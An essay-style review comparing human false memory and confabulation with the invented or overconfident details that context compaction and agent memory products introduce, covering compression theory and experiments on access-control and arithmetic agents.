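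The two kinds of error are harder to compare on confidence than the table suggests. Phantom recollection makes people's confidence a poor guide to whether a memory is true. A compactor's errors look just as confident, because it writes plain statements whether or not it had grounds for doubt. But a model also assigns probabilities, and these can contain information that its text lacks. In the experiment with recombined pairs, Cao and colleagues measured the log-odds that GPT-4.1 gave to "old" over "new", where zero means even odds. With names that belonged to twenty pairs, the average was 8.3 for studied pairs and about zero for new ones. The model accepted half of the new pairs, but a stricter cut-off would probably have removed many of these errors without losing many real pairs. A summary in ordinary prose discards such differences. It can even remove stated doubts, as when Chu's agents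 guessed that they might need permission and the compactor recorded a requirement.

Neither a DRM participant nor an agent after compaction can go back to the original, though somebody else usually can. Min and Chen point out that whether an entry has a source can be settled at the moment of compaction, without knowing how the rest of the task will go. Checking a lure only requires looking for a word in a list, but checking a rewritten constraint is harder because it requires deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the models that Liu and Zhao used as gatekeepers were poor at such judgments. Someone can confirm from the history that nobody asked for an invented to-do, but that does not make the to-do wrong.

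### Misremembering and confabulation

Philosophers of memory distinguish two ways of being sincerely wrong about the past. *Misremembering* (Robins, 2016) bases its account of the first on the DRM test. In this test, a person who studies a list containing *nurse* and *hospital* may recall *doctor*, which was not on it. The person has retained much of the list and would not have thought of *doctor* without it. Robins calls this misremembering. In confabulation, the person's account has no such basis in the event. An example is a patient with severe memory loss who describes going to the office yesterday, when they actually spent the day in a hospital bed.

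In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017), Sven Bernecker defines confabulation as an apparent memory that does not depend in the right way on an earlier experience, so that a different experience would have left the account unchanged. On this view, a confabulation can be true by luck.

In *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (2016), Kourken Michaelian treats remembering as a way of imagining the past that doesn't need a trace of the original event. He distinguishes two kinds of error by whether the process that produces the memory is reliable. A person misremembers when a reliable process gets something wrong on one occasion, and confabulates when the process is unreliable.

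AI researchers use these words more loosely. According to *Confabulation* (2024), some prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because it does not imply that a model perceives anything, but many papers use the two interchangeably. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) comes closer to the philosophers' usage. It reserves "confabulation" for wrong answers that persist however one runs the model, probably because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or cannot reach it. It calls errors that a model makes despite having the knowledge "semantic illusions". By this definition, a rewritten constraint would be a semantic illusion, because the compactor had access to the request.

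Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, describe what may be a machine case of confabulation. They studied agents that, after failing a task, write themselves a note about what went wrong and then try again. The agents used GPT-3.5 Turbo and did tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. One agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. The simulator restated this task before every attempt, but all fourteen of the agent's notes were about a tomato and a microwave. In 16 tasks where the notes had become repetitive, none of the 121 notes named the right object. A later model, GPT-4o mini, always named it.

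Under Robins's distinction, the recalled *doctor* and the entry about Leslie are both misremembering, because both errors depend on something retained. The tomato looks like confabulation, but this is less certain than the paper's term "memory confabulation" suggests. In another task, the agent had followed a search route from an earlier room layout. If the tomato also came from another task, the agent had kept something real but attached it to the wrong episode, which is a failure of source monitoring. Dixit and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it counts any note that omits the target object as confabulated, including a true remark about a drawer that the agent forgot to open.

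Michaelian's account leads to the same verdicts on these cases for different reasons, but it is hard to tell from it how broadly to judge reliability. Compactors are reliable if one counts all their entries and much less so if one counts only the to-dos. GPT-3.5's notes were useless in those 16 tasks, but the researchers had picked the tasks because the notes were repetitive. The same problem arises for human memory, which is fairly reliable in general but unreliable for the DRM lists that produce the most false recall.

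In *Confabulation and Constructive Memory* (2019), Robins raises a different objection to theories of this type. If the job of memory is to build plausible accounts of the past, then a healthy system will sometimes produce errors, and it becomes hard to explain why confabulation is a malfunction.

The retention view has its own difficulty with the DRM test. If *doctor* came to mind during study, the participant later remembers a real thought and is wrong only about its source. If it came to mind at the test, the participant built it from general knowledge, prompted by the list. The answer sheet looks the same in both cases. Intrusions blur the boundary further, since recalling *gentle* depends only slightly on having studied *nurse*. Misremembering and confabulation may therefore be two ends of a scale, though the distinction would still be useful for clear cases.

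The theories differ most over entries that are correct but have no source. Suppose a compactor records that the agent decided to skip a step. The history contains no such decision, but the agent had been about to skip the step. Bernecker would still call this entry a confabulation because it has the wrong origin, while Michaelian could count it as a success if the process that produced it is generally reliable. Many of the unsupported entries compactors write are correct, so the choice of theory affects how one describes much of their output.

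Bernecker's criterion has the advantage of being testable on a machine. Nobody can make a person relive the same day with one detail changed, but an agent can restart from a saved state, as Chu's agents did, with a different film, friend or object in its history. If the entry about Leslie changes with the request, it depends on the request, even if it reports the request badly. If the notes still mention a tomato after someone has replaced the mug with a plate, they never depended on the task.

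## Whether false detail is the price of any compression

Both kinds of error occur in a memory that is smaller than the experience it records, which suggests an argument that false detail is unavoidable. A memory with limited room has to lose some details. The best way to reconstruct a lost detail is to fill in what is typical, because that is usually what happened. When it isn't, the reconstruction contains something false. If this argument is right, *doctor* and the compactor's invented to-dos both result from fitting a long experience into a small space, and only more space could remove them.

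The first step of the argument is a mathematical fact, but the later steps depend on what counts as a good reconstruction and on whether the reader of the memory has to give a definite answer.

### How much accuracy a given size can buy

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with compression that loses something. *The geometry of efficient codes* describes it as covering cases in which a channel is too small to carry the whole message. The rate *R* is the number of bits that the memory may use, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The distortion *D* is the average error in what comes back out. For every rate there is a lowest distortion that any method of encoding, *Q*, can reach:

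*D*(*R*) = the smallest *D*<sub>*Q*</sub> among all encodings with *R*<sub>*Q*</sub> ≤ *R*, where *D*<sub>*Q*</sub> = E[*d*(*x*, *x̂*)]

Here *x* is the original, *x̂* is the reconstruction, *d* measures how bad it is to return *x̂* in place of *x*, and E stands for the average over all originals. One can also choose the encoding that minimises *D*<sub>*Q*</sub> + *βR*<sub>*Q*</sub>, where *β* is the weight given to each bit. A high *β* leads to strong compression.

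If there are more possible originals than *R* bits can distinguish, some of them must share a code, and nobody who sees only the code can tell them apart. Any memory that is too small, in a brain or a computer, must therefore lose information. *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory* applies the same reasoning to what people briefly hold in mind, and shows how groups of neurons could implement the trade-off between memory size and accuracy.

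The theory doesn't supply the error measure *d*. Whoever applies it has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and can also set a penalty for leaving a blank. If that penalty is smaller than the one for a wrong detail, the best encoding for a small memory may leave blanks.

### An illustration with nine words

In a hypothetical example, nine words fit a medical theme, and an experimenter shows eight of them, leaving one out at random. A participant later remembers the theme and that one of the nine was missing, but not which one. Identifying the missing word would take log<sub>2</sub>(9), or about 3.17 bits. Without those bits, the participant can still write down all nine words, getting eight right and one false.

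Suppose a hit gains *g* points, a false word loses *c* points and an omission scores zero. Writing all nine words scores 8*g* − *c*, which is positive when *c* is less than 8*g*. More generally, a word with probability *p* of having been shown is worth writing down if *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *g*). Here *p* is 8/9 for every word.

Now suppose the penalty for a false word is five times the reward for a hit, and the participant can remember one extra bit. That bit could record whether the missing word is in a group of four or in the remaining five.

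| Memory of the gap | Best policy | Average score, in hits | False words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Write all nine | 3 | 1 |
| Which group it is in (1 bit) | Write only the other group | 4.44 | 0 |
| Which word it is (3.17 bits) | Write the eight shown | 8 | 0 |

In the middle row, the memory is still incomplete, but the best answer contains no false word. It also leaves out three or four words that were shown. If the penalty for a false word is only twice the gain from a hit, the same bit changes nothing, because writing all nine words is still best. So the same memory can lead to a false word under one scoring rule and none under another.

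The participant could also write all nine words and add that one of them was not shown, though they don't know which. That answer is entirely true, needs no extra bits, and contains everything the participant knows, including the doubt that a bare list leaves out. The false detail comes from turning an uncertain memory into a list of definite words, the only form a free recall test accepts.

In real DRM lists, unlike in the illustration, the missing word is always the lure rather than a random word. Someone who knows how psychologists build these lists can leave out *doctor* without remembering any of the words, which may be part of why warnings about the illusion help. Without that knowledge, people have good reason to think *doctor* was there, since a collection of medical words usually includes it. Because the lists are designed to make a sensible guess wrong, they probably make filling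 gaps look more error-prone than it is in daily life.

### Memory as efficient compression

Some psychologists, including Daniel Schacter, who worked with Payne on the sleep experiments, see memory distortions as by-products of a system that supports useful abilities such as generalising, recognising things quickly and thinking creatively. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020) go further in *Optimal forgetting*, arguing that such distortions result from using limited storage well, even if accurate recall is the only aim.

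In their theory, called semantic compression, the brain has a generative model, a statistical model of how hidden causes produce experiences. For a text, the hidden causes might be its topics. The brain stores the causes it infers and later uses the model to rebuild the experience. The model also determines the error measure, so a change that leaves the inferred topics intact counts as a small error.

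To test this on word lists, Nagy and colleagues trained a neural network to compress each 40-word excerpt from Wikipedia into a hundred numbers and then reconstruct it, ignoring word order. The network recalled DRM lists better than lists of unrelated words, but it also produced the lures about as often as the studied words. The researchers then trained further versions with increasing values of *β*. Recall of studied words fell steadily. Recall of lures began near zero, rose, and fell back to near zero once compression was so strong that even the theme was lost.

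In this model, therefore, false detail peaks at moderate compression, because a large memory leaves few gaps to fill and a very small one has no theme to fill them from. People show something similar over time. Nagy and colleagues cite experiments in which recall of studied words dropped sharply over three weeks while recall of lures barely changed, and another in which lure recall approached zero after two months. Mak's groups showed the start of this pattern within twelve hours.

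The match with human forgetting is looser than it sounds, because the theory doesn't determine how much *β* should rise per day. Nagy and colleagues had to set the starting value to fit immediate recall. As *β* increased from there, lure recall rose at first in the network trained on Wikipedia but declined slightly in one trained on artificial text. They also trained a separate network for each level of compression, so the results don't show a single memory fading over time.

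Their chess simulation shows a benefit of the same tendency. They trained networks on different shares of a collection of about 250,000 board positions, from 0.1% to 90%. With more training, the networks rebuilt real positions much more accurately but improved far less on boards with the pieces shuffled at random. Human players show the same pattern. Knowing what is typical helps with ordinary material but only a little with material that breaks the usual patterns.

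*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) connects this idea to consolidation. In the simulation, one network represents the hippocampus and memorises each event after a single exposure. It then replays the events to train a second, generative network, which gradually takes over recall. In an extended version, the first network stores the predictable parts of an event as concepts and only the surprising parts in detail. When Spens and Burgess lowered the threshold for how surprising a part must be to be stored in detail, the system stored more and distorted less.

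They also gave the extended version DRM lists, after training it on simple stories. It assigned each word a score between 0 and 1, and they counted every word above 0.5 as recalled. Lures often passed, and did so more often with longer lists, as happens with people. The 0.5 cut-off is a scoring rule, and in the terms of the nine-word example, it is right only if a false word is exactly as bad as a hit is good. A higher cut-off would exclude some lures, and probably some studied words too. Compression explains why *doctor* gets a high score, but that score counts as a false memory only because it is above the cut-off.

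The simulation fits the sleep experiments less well. Its distortions grow as the generative network takes over, and Spens and Burgess cite evidence that human distortions increase with sleep. But in the word-list experiments the increase is small at best, and much of the distortion seems to be present before sleep. The extended version can account for this, because in it storing concepts distorts a memory from the start. That makes comparing sleep with a day awake a weak test of the theory.

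For images, *A compressed code for memory discrimination* links heavier compression to more false alarms, in which people mistake a similar new picture for one they have studied.

### The same idea with a language model

In a later simulation, a language model stands in for the neocortex, which brings the theory close to context summaries. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, Spens and Burgess (2026) compressed each of 500 short stories into a single vector (a list of numbers that takes up the space of one token). They could also add the phrases that the language model, Mistral 7B, predicted least well. The model then rebuilt each story. Larger memories gave more accurate stories, ranging from pure imagination to the full text.

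In one story, Jane oversleeps on the first day of a new job and arrives an hour late. When the model rebuilt the story from the vector alone, Jane still overslept, but she also missed her alarm, struggled to find the office building and got lost. These additions are things that typically happen to people who are late for work. Spens and Burgess then trained the model on its own reconstructions to simulate consolidation, and the stories moved further from the originals. They call the result an approximation of an approximation, which also describes a second summary written from the first.

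Spens and Burgess also asked the model about stories it had not yet learned. When asked why Jane was late, it suggested traffic and explained that, without more context, this was a common reason. When asked what a girl called Ava wanted to learn, it answered that she wanted to ride a bike, but in the story she wanted to swim. When asked what had happened to Eric's wife, who had died, it replied that the story gave no information. Only the answer about Ava is a false detail, because the model presented a guess as fact. The researchers picked these three examples for a table, so the examples don't show how often each response occurs, but they are evidence that a model that sometimes invents missing details does not always do so.

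### Why a system guesses without saying so

Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute many confident errors of language models to training and the usual tests, which reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer scores a point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score nothing, then *c* is zero in the nine-word example, and guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know", however small the chance of being right.

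Their work also concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as phone numbers. A model has to guess these if they were missing from its training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, set this problem aside and study the effect of limited memory alone. In their set-up, a system is given a set of facts scattered at random among a vast number of plausible statements. Everything outside the set counts as false, so the system has no unknown facts to guess. It only has to remember which statements were in the set and give each statement a confidence between 0 and 1.

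Guo and Li prove that, if training uses the standard logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence, the best use of a small memory is to remember all the facts and accept some falsehoods along with them. Every fact gets the same confidence, *x*\*. A fraction *q*\* of the false statements gets exactly the same confidence, and the rest get zero. The memory required is

bits per fact = log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*\*)

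With one bit per fact, the system gives half of all false statements the same confidence as true ones. With ten bits, that share falls to about one in a thousand. Raising the confidence threshold for accepting a statement cannot help, because any threshold that excludes these false statements also excludes every fact.

To check the prediction, they trained small neural networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of fifteen letters. They also fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 thirteen-digit numbers, either random or taken from real books. Some false items did end up among the true ones at high confidence. The small networks stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made, and the language model stored 14% to 22% more.

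This is the best support for the claim that compression necessarily produces false detail, since the optimal small memory accepts false items instead of forgetting true ones. But the result concerns degrees of confidence, so false detail may still be avoidable. The confidence *x*\* depends on how training weighs the two kinds of error. If they count equally, the best value is 1/(1 + *q*\*), which is two-thirds for a memory with one bit per fact. In a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, two-thirds of the statements that receive this confidence would be true. The system would then report its uncertainty accurately, and a false detail would appear only when a later step turned two-thirds into a plain yes.

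Guo and Li also prove that, as the number of plausible statements grows without limit, a memory that accepts no falsehoods needs unlimited storage per fact, unless it rejects everything. In practice the count is finite. About 31 bits per number would be enough to store their 10,000 thirteen-digit numbers exactly, so perfect accuracy is possible but takes a lot of storage.

Requiring a reconstruction to look real also encourages filling gaps. Compressed images rebuilt for accuracy alone tend to be blurry, because a blur is a safe average of the possible details. Blau and Michaeli's rate-distortion-perception trade-off therefore adds a third quantity, which measures how much reconstructions as a group differ from real originals. Nagy and colleagues mention it as a possible remedy for the blurring.

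The nine-word example shows how such a demand can make an answer less accurate. A genuine list has eight words, so the participant has to drop one at random to produce a list that looks right. One time in nine this gives the correct list. Otherwise the answer omits a word that was shown and includes the one that was not, which makes two errors. The average is 1.78 errors, compared with exactly one for the list of nine, although the memory behind both answers is the same.

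Something similar may happen in compaction. A prompt that requires headings for decisions, open to-dos and pending requests defines what a finished summary looks like, so a compactor may fill every section even when it has little to report. One could test this conjecture by comparing required headings with optional ones.

### A lower limit on the size of a summary

Tirmazi and colleagues study the context that an agent carries forward, whereas Guo and Li's theorem is about what a model learns in training. They treat compaction as a game in which a compactor sees the history and writes a message of at most *B* bits. A question arrives afterwards, and a reader must answer it from the message alone. Their main theorem shows that this game is equivalent to a well-studied problem in computer science, in which Alice sends Bob a single message and Bob must use it to answer a question that only he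 knows. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a given level is exactly as long as the shortest message Alice could send to meet the same limit.

The two problems have the same structure, so known results about messages also apply to summaries. Suppose an agent has recorded which outside software packages a project uses, and the user may later ask whether any of them is on some list of packages with security flaws. A summary that always allows a correct answer must identify the whole set of packages, so compaction saves essentially no space on that information.

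Such details are small enough to keep. By the same formula, 200 packages out of a million take under 350 bytes with an ideal encoding, and a plain list of their names would be short compared with most summaries. An instruction such as Wang's "do not delete anything until told to" is shorter still. Lack of room therefore can't be the main reason that compactors drop such details. The compactor has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need, and it sometimes chooses badly.

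The theorem covers only one compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that later rounds can only discard more, but they don't establish how fast errors accumulate. The theorem doesn't cover questions chosen by someone who has already read the summary. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Each answer receives a score between 0 and 1, and whoever sets up the game decides what score "I don't know" receives. The result limits how many questions a reader can answer correctly from a short summary, but the reader doesn't have to answer the others falsely.

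In an experiment, they gave the reader no such option. They put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and ran Anthropic's compaction service on them. They stated in the prompt that the only later task would be to say whether a given address had been in the set. Afterwards they asked 200 questions, half about addresses from the set and half about other addresses from the same collection. They did this three times with different random samples.

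The summaries were about 1,800 characters long, enough to copy out about 30 of the addresses. Instead, the model kept the gist, describing the set in general terms (fake payment pages, links to malicious software, Canadian topics), and wrote that exact recall would be impossible. It then answered 51%, 54% and 56% of the questions wrong, no better than chance. With all the addresses still in its context, it got 2% wrong.

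| Run | Addresses from the set that the model accepted | Other addresses that the model accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 21% | 28% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |

The other addresses came from the same collection and fitted the description equally well, so they served as lures. Acceptance rates varied widely between runs, probably because the summaries contained different advice on how to guess. In the first run, the model nearly always answered no and so missed almost every address it should have recognized. In the third, it accepted about half of the lures. Since the summaries held almost no information about individual addresses, the false yeses came from the guessing policy, and a stricter policy only replaced them with false noes.

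A Bloom filter is a data structure that always accepts a stored item but sometimes accepts one that was never stored. With the same number of bits as the model's memory, it would do better, answering only about a third of the questions wrongly. All its mistakes would be false acceptances, and it would accept about 63% of the addresses that were never stored, more than the model did in any run. So when the reader must answer yes or no and both kinds of mistake count equally, the more efficient memory makes more errors of the *doctor* kind. This agrees with Guo and Li's theorem, but it holds only under those conditions. Tirmazi and colleagues tested one service with one model and one task, and do not claim that other compactors would do as badly.

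None of this explains very well why the compactor itself invents details, because it still has the user's request in its input. Theories of compression fit the later stage better, when an agent has only the summary and fills in what the summary leaves out.

### Ways out and their costs

The most direct way to avoid invented text is to delete parts of the history without rewriting anything. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a system in which the agent, while working, labels each stretch as exploration, such as searching and reading files, or as action, such as editing them. For every action, the agent also names the explorations that action relied on. When the context grows too long, a fixed program that uses no language model removes old actions first, because their effects survive in the files. It removes an exploration only after removing every action that relied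 on it. Within each stretch, it removes reasoning and bulky output first, and it never removes what the user wrote.

Semenov and Dorofeev report that one session completed 89 tasks in a row, across 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a fresh session for each task. This is stronger evidence that earlier work didn't interfere with later tasks than that the session remembered it. If fresh sessions do equally well, the tasks can't have depended much on what came before.

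The system also has drawbacks. The agent has to label its work correctly, and a missing link can lead the program to delete something the agent still needs. Deletion can also be expensive, because model providers charge less when a prompt begins the same way as the last one, and each deletion changes the beginning. Semenov and Dorofeev add that, in the worst case, their method spends more on prompts than it would with no such discount.

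They also claim that the design rules out inventions caused by compression, since no model takes part in the deleting. This is slightly too strong, because when an exploration ends, the agent writes a description of what it learned, which is meant to outlast the original material. That description is a small summary by a language model, though the agent writes it with the evidence still in view and before space runs out.

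Deletion also uses space less efficiently than rewriting. Tirmazi and colleagues prove this with a case in which the history contains an arbitrary selection from *n* known items, and the question is which items it contains. A rewritten summary can use one yes-or-no mark per item, or *n* bits. A method that can only keep or drop original items needs *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits in the worst case. With 1,024 items, rewriting takes 1,024 bits and deletion takes up to 10,240. On agent tasks, deletion-only methods did no better than ordinary summaries, even though the summaries contained invented details. An agent can still invent something to fill the gap a deletion leaves, like the agent that made up a bug after losing its task.

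A summary can instead state only the theme. "The list contained medical words" is short and true, but a reader can't learn from it whether *dentist* was on the list. In the web-address experiment, the summaries were mostly accurate descriptions of the set, and the errors came when the model had to answer specific questions from them. A summary that gives only the theme is safe if its reader can decline such questions or look up the answers elsewhere.

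Marking uncertainty preserves more. A compactor could write that the agent *probably* needs approval, or that it inferred a to-do and the user did not request it. This takes only a few extra words per entry, but the marks have to be accurate. The compactor may not know which entries are doubtful, and a warning on every line would not help the agent tell them apart. Guo and Li's result also limits what marks can do. If a memory gives true and false items the same confidence, the reader can learn from an accurate mark what share of them to expect to be false, but not which ones. The reader must also be able to act on the mark. In the web-address experiment, the summaries contained clear warnings that they were unreliable, but the model still had to answer yes or no.

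The remaining option is to store the original elsewhere and put a pointer to it in the summary. Guo and Li note that access to outside information removes the limit on memory, which is why letting a model look things up reduces its errors. This requires storage, and each lookup takes time and tokens. Rereading the whole history for each question would take too much of both, so a pointer has to lead to the right passage. Pointers also take up room in the summary. In an archive of a thousand word lists, it takes about ten bits to identify one list, three times what it would take to name the missing word. A pointer therefore makes sense for a long document but not for a single small fact, which the summary might as well state. The agent also has to realise that something is missing before it will use a pointer, and it is less likely to do so when the summary reads as complete.

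## How agents treat the summaries they inherit

An agent that continues from a summary cannot see how the summary was produced. It can judge how far to trust the summary only from its wording and any information the system provides about it.

### How systems introduce a summary

When Codex uses a readable summary, it puts a short notice in front that another language model started to solve the problem and produced a summary of its thinking process, though the same model often writes the summary and continues from it in separate calls. The notice presents the summary as a model's thinking and not as a record of events, but the agent still can't tell which lines came from a tool and which the compactor inferred.

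Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, uses a stronger notice. Min and Chen quote its instruction to treat the summary as "background reference, NOT as active instructions". This should help against invented to-dos and rewritten constraints, which do damage when an agent follows them. It should help less against false facts, because an agent can regard the \$531.00 for a roommate as background and still add it to the total.

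Min and Chen argue that after compaction an agent cannot tell what the environment established from what the compactor inferred, and treats both as fact. Their results only partly support this. On ten AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in every run with their filter but failed at least twice without it. In four of the ten tasks, they traced the failure to an unsupported entry.

### What memory products do to a casual remark

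Products such as mem0 and LangMem keep memories for an agent between sessions. They use a language model to read a conversation and store short statements. Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, studied what happens to a remark when it is stored this way and what an agent then does with it.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) used an agent that controls access to a company's systems. A person can be a viewer, editor, admin or owner, in increasing order of rights. The agent grants or denies each request, or escalates it if it can't reliably determine the person's role.

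In one experiment, someone mentions early in a conversation that Alice has become an admin. The conversation moves on, and Alice later becomes a viewer again. When the conversation included this change, two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, both stored it, and an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept Alice as an admin, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

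Those percentages correspond to 11 and 12 requests out of 16, so the products differ by one request. The rates also depend on the mix of requests, since a request that a viewer is allowed to make cannot count as a wrong grant.

No product could have recorded a correction it never received. mem0 recorded that Alice "was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", so an agent that knew today's date could have worked out the entry's age. Kwon's complaint that the stored entry gives no sign of its age is therefore not quite right. LangMem's entry is worse, because it dates the promotion to "last week", which becomes false as time passes.

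An agent may fail to use a correction even when it has one. *STALE* (2026) tested language models on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly conflicts with an old memory. Models that recognised a memory was out of date did not always apply the new information. Questions that assumed the old information was still true also misled models easily.

Kwon also claims that the rewriting removes doubt. In one test, mem0 received five versions of the remark about Alice, with four models doing the rewriting. Each model stored at least four of the five as flat statements. But none of the five contained a word such as "probably", and one began "Just confirming", so mem0 had no hedges to remove, although it did remove signs that the remark was an aside.

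A smaller test of a third product, Zep, is better evidence, because its remarks contained real hedges:

- From "probably an admin", Zep produced no flat statement for any of twelve people.
- From "rumor has it", it produced one for eleven of the twelve.
- When the remark named who had made the claim, Zep dropped the speaker in all twelve cases.

Zep also kept the original remark, so it stored the doubt alongside an entry that left it out. Whether a hedge survives thus seems to depend on its form. It also depends on the instructions. When Kwon told the rewriting model to keep hedges and never turn a tentative claim into a settled one, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. The agent still acted on statements people had made confidently.

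### Wording matters more than the stated source

Rewriting can change both how certain a statement sounds and who it is attributed to. To separate these effects, Kwon bypassed the memory products and put differently worded versions of the same false claim directly into the agent's prompt. The claim was about Alice, who was actually a viewer. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

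| Wording of the claim that Alice is an admin | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "A user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| According to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
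| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 81% figure recurs because every model received the same fixed set of requests, and any agent that fully accepts the claim wrongly grants requests at that rate. It is therefore one result, not separate measurements. Naming a user as the source made a clear difference only for Haiku, and naming an official record made no difference. Expressions of doubt made a large difference, particularly for the two Claude models.

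Kwon ruled out a general lean towards granting requests as the explanation in three of the models by reversing the error, so that Alice was really an admin but the memory listed her as a viewer. When the memory stated this flatly, all three models denied every legitimate request. When the statement was hedged, Sonnet and Llama escalated instead, while GPT-4o mini still denied.

Not every hedge worked. Four of the five models granted requests as often when given "Alice is reportedly an admin" as when given the flat statement. In their written reasons, GPT-4o mini and Llama ignored "reportedly" in all 19 grants that Kwon examined for each, while Sonnet mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of its 19 and granted the request anyway. A stored "reportedly" may therefore protect an agent very little, even if the agent notices it, though a model's stated reasons are an imperfect guide to how it reached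 a decision.

In a second task, an agent approved expenses using a memory that overstated the remaining budget. All three confident wordings again produced the same rate of wrong approvals, 38% on every model. Hedges worked less well than before, and "probably" had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen.

An agent that inherits a statement has only the sentence, and how confident it sounds may come from the model that rewrote it. The wording is therefore as poor a guide to accuracy for the agent as vividness is for people who falsely remember *doctor*.

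### Stores that build confidence or drop the origin

Some memory systems add confidence by design. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a store that reorganises itself when idle, which the paper compares to sleep. It raises the confidence of facts that an agent has recalled and used, lowers that of others, and archives any that fall below 0.1. Use reasonably suggests that a fact is relevant but is only weak evidence that it is true. If an agent kept granting Alice's requests based on an outdated record, the record's confidence would presumably rise with use.

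*Use and Disuse* (2026) separates knowledge from the episode in which the agent learned it. It instructs the model to write about the subject itself and leave out how the assistant discovered it. Knowledge extracted in an earlier round "is not judged again", although a later statement may revise it. This keeps details from being lost through repeated rewriting, but it also preserves mistakes and leaves no record of how they got in. Min and Chen's filter has a milder form of the same weakness because it accepts the previous summary as a source.

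Anand and colleagues handle conflicts more carefully in their merging instructions. If two memories disagree, the model must keep both, along with any dates or conditions, without choosing between them. The merged text must also retain at least 45% of the meaningful words in the originals. Dropping a single "probably" would barely change that percentage, so keeping hedges depends on the instructions and on the prompts used to check for missing content.

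### Warnings and a second source

If agents trust confident statements too much, an obvious remedy is to warn them. Kwon tried two warnings in the access-control task. The first was a label stating that the entry came from an earlier record and that nobody had verified it. The second was an instruction not to trust the entry and to escalate any decision that depended on it. The table shows how often agents wrongly granted a request when the memory was false, and how often they needlessly escalated one when the memory was true.

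| Model | False memory, no warning | False memory, label | False memory, instruction | True memory, no warning | True memory, label | True memory, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
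| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The label changed little on three of the models. On the two Claude models it prevented most wrong grants, but it also made them escalate many requests they should have granted. The instruction prevented every wrong grant because the agents stopped deciding anything. Kwon calls this abdication, which is a little unfair, because the instruction told them to escalate when the memory was their only information. They had no other information about Alice's role, so no wording could have helped them tell a true entry from a false one.

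The Hermes notice falls between the two warnings. It contains an order but doesn't specify what the agent should do when a decision depends on the summary. Kwon did not test the notice, and the results for the label suggest that the notice's effect would vary by model.

Agents did much better when they had something to check the memory against. Kwon added a staff directory that listed Alice's real role and told the agent to verify the memory against it. Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama then made the right decision every time, without escalating, whether the memory was true or false. They also followed the directory when the memory was a plain statement with no warning. However, the directory was always right, and the prompt described it as authoritative. The experiment therefore shows that agents can use a better source when told which one is better. It doesn't show what they would do with two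 records of equal standing or with an outdated directory.

### A wrong conclusion without its basis

Sometimes an agent can't correct a mistake even after a person points it out. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, examined this with short arithmetic and logic problems. In one, a customer buys 7 notebooks at \$4 and 9 pens at \$2, for a total of \$46. A note in the problem wrongly gives the pens subtotal as \$27, so the model arrives at \$55 and uses that figure in later turns. A second session then begins with only a short memory of the first. The user explains that the pens subtotal is wrong and asks for the corrected total, without supplying it.

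If the memory contains only the conclusion that the total was \$55, the model cannot work out \$46. Kwon acknowledges that this follows from how the test works. The experiment measures whether the model admits that it cannot answer, and compares this with an empty memory, which is just as useless for the calculation. The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong rather than refusals, from 96 runs per cell. The last column comes from a variant in which the model had to fill in a number, and shows how often it entered the old wrong total.

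| Model | Memory with the wrong conclusion | Empty memory | Old wrong total, when a number was mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 86% | 3% | not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 54% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |

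For four of the eight models, a memory with the wrong conclusion was worse than no memory. The other four, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, declined to answer in both cases. The models may not divide this cleanly, because a footnote reports that GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 29% of the time in a run with more random output. Grok's wrong answers always repeated the old total, but more than half of the wrong answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were new numbers. The old conclusion seems to have made those two models more likely to answer, without determining what they answered.

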